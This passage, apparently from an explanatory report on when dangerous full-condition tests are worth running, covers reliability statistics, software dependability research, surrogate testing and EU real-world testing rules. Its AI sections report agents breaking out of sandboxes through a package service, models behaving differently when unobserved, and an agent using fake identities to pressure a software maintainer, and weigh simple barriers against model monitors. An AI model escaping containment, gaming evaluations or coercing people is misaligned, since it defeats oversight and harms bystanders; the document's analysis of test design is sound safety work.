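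If the test could do as much damage as the fault itself, as at Chernobyl, then H equals L. With q at 1 percent, the cost rises to 40 + 0.01 × 5,000, or $90 million, and the test is no longer worth running. The chance of a hidden fault would have to be above about 2.3 percent to justify it.

The rule ignores false alarms and assumes that a fault, if present, will eventually cause the whole loss. It also assumes that an untested component goes into service. Suppose the component's service is worth $80 million to its owner. The expected loss from a hidden fault is 2 percent of $5,000 million, or $100 million, so without a test the owner should leave the component on the shelf. A test could still be valuable, because a clean result would make the component safe enough to use. But it would be worth about $59 million, compared with $79 million if the untested component would otherwise go into service,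 because leaving it on the shelf already avoids the loss. The people arguing over Starliner's return disagreed about whether use should be the default, as well as about the thrusters.

### Estimating the chance of a hidden fault

The hardest number to estimate is p, because it is the chance of a fault that nobody has seen. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If engineers and managers disagreed this much about p in the example, the engineers would value the full test at about $40 million and the managers at about $40,000.

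To decide, a team only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. It might estimate p from how often earlier components of the same kind passed their surrogate tests and then failed a full one. If three of 40 did, the best estimate is 7.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.6 to 20 percent. The whole interval is above the 1.1 percent threshold for the first test in the example, so that test is worth running even though nobody knows p to within a factor of ten. The interval includes the 2.3 percent threshold for the more dangerous test, so the case for running that one is less certain.

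This method needs a record of similar components, which a new kind of component lacks. The people who designed the surrogate tests may then be the only ones who feel able to guess, and they have reasons to think their tests missed little. Outsiders can be wrong too, as most of the forecasters in the 2025 biology trial were when they expected AI to help novices far more than it did. It seems sensible to have several people write down their estimates separately, before anyone knows how the test would affect the schedule.

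### Who pays when a test does harm

The rule adds up everyone's costs, but whoever decides on a test may bear only some of them. In the dangerous version of the example, a company that would pay for only a tenth of the harm would count $5 million instead of $50 million. Its own total cost would be $45 million, so it would run the test even though the test would cost society more than society would gain.

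A company can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it would bear only a tenth of the loss in service, it would value even the safer test at about $7 million and refuse to run it. Companies can therefore test too little or too dangerously, depending on whether other people bear the harm from failures in service or from the test itself.

Making testers liable for damage brings their costs closer to society's, though a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability also doesn't make the test fair. The people near a dangerous test may gain nothing from it, and a net benefit to society is a weak reason to expose them without their consent. If a test endangers a few identifiable people, their consent should come before any weighing of costs and benefits. Nobody could get consent from everyone in a whole region, so a public authority has to decide on tests that endanger one, and it should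 not be the authority that wants the test.

### What a run of successes proves

The rule applies to full-condition tests meant to find a fault. People also use them to show that a component is reliable, which usually takes many more tests.

Suppose a component fails in a fraction *f* of uses, and each test is an independent sample of those uses. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

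**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is a little too high when *n* is small.

| Successes, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success, like the Frigate Bird shot, therefore rules out only a weapon that almost always fails. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

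The bound also holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. They would learn little about how a torpedo performs at other latitudes from 300 successful shots at one latitude, or about how a model responds to other prompts from 300 runs on one prompt.

A few tests can still be very likely to find a fault that appears often. If a fault appears in one run out of five, seven runs have about an 80 percent chance of revealing it, which is the value of d in the example. If it appears in one run out of a hundred, reaching the same chance takes about 160 runs. Valve A's extra drag appeared often, so a few blowdowns were enough to expose it.

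### Software that must almost never fail

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this arithmetic to extreme reliability requirements in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Safety standards for airliners call for less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a team would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running at once.

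Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to plot how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults and extrapolate the curve, but they found that this still required far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the only direct way to check that the failures are independent is to wait for some that coincide, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

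Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, apparently because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

Butler and Finelli argued that testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability, though they accepted that it can establish more modest levels. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked how much other evidence could add. They found that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again. An engineer could be confident of a billion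 hours without failure after a thousand hours of testing only if already extremely confident before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that design reviews or experience with similar programs could justify such confidence, so they largely agreed with Butler and Finelli.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) later offered a partial answer in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They considered a complex safety system backed up by one so simple that it might contain no faults. Suppose the complex system fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one contains any fault. The chance of both failing in an emergency is then at most one in a million. Engineers don't have to assume that the two systems fail independently, because they can't fail together if the simple one is perfect. A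 few thousand tests can measure the complex system's failure rate, but the chance that the simple one contains a fault has to come from mathematical proof and careful review, and somebody still has to judge how far to trust those.

This reply gives AI developers a reason to put a simple barrier behind a complicated one. A missing network cable is a better candidate for a barrier that never fails than a second language model watching the first, which is much too complex. A restricted connection may look simple without being so, as OpenAI found when its agents broke out through the service that supplied their software packages.

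### Running the cheap tests first

Whether a full-condition test is worth it also depends on whether a better surrogate is available. In the first example, the full test has a net benefit of about $34 million. Suppose the team could instead spend $5 million on a more realistic test stand that is harmless and has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault. Its benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $4,950 million, or about $50 million, so its net benefit is about $45 million. The cheaper test is the better first choice, although it is less likely to find the fault.

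If the team finds no fault on the test stand, the chance of a hidden fault falls from 2 percent to about 1 percent. The full test's benefit then falls to about $40 million, less than its cost of $45 million, so the team can reasonably skip it. This is roughly the reasoning behind a live-fire waiver.

However, the result depends on the test stand being as likely to find the fault as the team thinks. If it has only a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, a clean result leaves p at 1.8 percent, and the full test is still worth about $71 million. Newport's staff would have been wise to ask which faults their range shots could detect before treating each clean result as reassurance.

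Teams usually start with analysis, then test single components, then larger assemblies, and finally the complete system under its operating conditions. At each stage, the team reassesses whether the next test is worth running and stops if it isn't. Dangerous tests belong late because the results of earlier ones can make them safer. For example, a tester can check in a simulated network whether an agent stays within its permitted targets before letting it attack a real network whose owner has agreed.

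There are two good reasons to depart from this order. Flaws become more expensive to fix as a design settles, so a full test of an early prototype may be worth more than a better test of the finished product. A few early full tests can also show whether the surrogates measure the right thing. If the Navy had fired even a few live torpedoes at old ships in the 1930s, it might have discovered the weak firing pin that hundreds of range shots had failed to reveal.

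### Testing the same thing both ways

The best way to find out how good a surrogate is is to run it and the full test on the same articles. An engineer might take 40 units, put each through the surrogate and then through the full test, and count how often the results agree. In an invented example:

| | Passed the full test | Failed the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the surrogate | 28 | 4 |
| Failed the surrogate | 2 | 6 |

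The two tests agree on 34 of the 40 units, or 85 percent. The top row gives a more useful number: four of the 32 units that passed the surrogate, or 12.5 percent, failed the full test. This is an estimate of p, which was hard to guess, although with so few units the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 29 percent. The two units that failed only the surrogate show how often it would cause unnecessary repairs.

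If a full test is very expensive, engineers can run it only on units that have passed the surrogate. They can still estimate p this way, but they can't identify unnecessary repairs. The surrogate also has to leave the units undamaged, so that both tests are run on units in the same condition. If a test destroys the unit, engineers have to pair two units that are as alike as possible, and some of the disagreement between the tests will come from differences between the units.

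Engineers can learn more from measurements than from pass/fail results. If a surrogate test reads 20 percent too low on every unit, they can correct the readings and keep using the test. No correction will help if the readings are right on average but widely scattered. Any comparison between the surrogate and the full-condition test holds only for the conditions it covered, because a valve that behaves normally in cool water can behave quite differently near boiling.

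It also helps to write down what the surrogate test predicts before running the full test. Otherwise people can too easily argue afterwards that the two results agreed. Valve grouping checks such predictions on part of a population, and deployment simulation compares its forecasts with real conversations after a release. A tester of hacking ability could similarly give one model the same task in a cyber range and on a consenting owner's network. In biology, testers can only compare one surrogate with a more realistic one.

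### Where the rule breaks down for AI models

The rule treats d as a property of the test, but for an AI model d also depends on whether the model recognises the test and has a reason to behave differently. In the example, a clean full test with d at 0.8 lowers the chance of a hidden fault from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. If the fault is a tendency to misbehave only when nobody is testing, d might be 0.1, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 1.8 percent. Because of the safe-to-dangerous shift, the developer can't easily find out which value of d is right.

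Models are also replaced often, so a slow test may end after most users have moved to a newer version. A valve, by contrast, may stay in service for decades, so its owner can spread the price of a test over many years. A model's test result is still somewhat useful if later versions have the same faults, which is plausible when they share training data and methods. In that case, METR's plan of occasional large trials with benchmarks in between could also work outside biology. But new training can introduce a fault that doesn't affect the surrogate's score, so each change makes the old bridging evidence less reliable.

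The harm may also spread beyond the test. An agent that gets onto the internet can do much the same damage as it could after a release, so H may be about as large as L, as in the case that reversed the answer in the example. Multiplying an unknown H by a small guess for q produces a number that looks more reliable than it is.

Testers can also underestimate q by considering only one run, when q has to cover the whole programme. Anthropic found about one break-in per 23,500 runs in its old tests. At that rate, a programme of 10,000 independent runs would have a 35 percent chance of at least one break-in.

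Even R is uncertain. An engineer can replace a weak spring, but a developer that finds a model secretly pursuing its own aims may not know how to remove them. The cost of repair could then be the cost of abandoning the model. With estimates this poor, people can't use the rule to decide whether to run a dangerous AI test. They can still use it to find which number they disagree about, and to check whether changing the test's design, such as by limiting its connections more tightly, would matter more than further argument about p.

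### The EU's rules for tests in the real world

European Union lawmakers have mostly tried to limit the harm a test can do. The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including certain uses in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. It generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, but it does apply to testing in real-world conditions. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original law, defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation.

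Under Article 60, a developer may run such a test before release only if it meets a list of conditions. The main ones are:

- The developer submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has to approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The people taking part give informed consent. Under Article 61, they must first learn the test's purpose, conditions and expected length, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
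- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, with a limit of six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards. The developer must report any serious incident, must suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately, and is liable for damage under the ordinary liability laws. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. However, outsiders won't be able to see most of these tests, because according to AGORA's copy of the law, only the authorities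 can view their entries in the EU database unless the developer agrees to publish them.

According to a recital to the law, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, these tests are meant to speed up development, and the safeguards are justified by the possible consequences for individuals. In the decision rule, the time limit and reversibility reduce H, while consent and liability deal with who bears it. Article 60 does not require the developer to show that a cheaper surrogate would be inadequate. An authority could, and probably should, ask about this when it reviews the plan, but it has only 30 days before its silence may count as approval.

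The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the AI Act in July 2026. Article 60, on real-world testing, had covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It now also covers high-risk AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices. For another group of products, which includes aircraft and now machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A state that allows them must adopt its own framework and notify the European Commission before using it.

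Article 60a keeps most of the safeguards, including consent and the time limit, but drops the condition that people can reverse the system's decisions. The omission is understandable, since nobody can undo a machine's movement after it has hit someone, but it removes a safeguard from the tests most likely to cause physical injury. The national frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, and they will have to replace reversibility with another safeguard, such as a physical barrier or an emergency stop.

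According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, Article 60 became applicable on 2 August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers can therefore use real-world tests to check whether their systems will meet requirements that don't yet apply.

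The rules would probably not have covered the hacking tests of July 2026, even if they had taken place in the EU. The testers were measuring how dangerous general-purpose models could be with their safeguards off, not testing a high-risk product for its intended purpose. The consent rules also protect a test's "subjects", whom the law defines as the people who participate in it. The software maintainer whom an agent used fake identities to pressure had not agreed to participate, and no testing plan could have named him beforehand.
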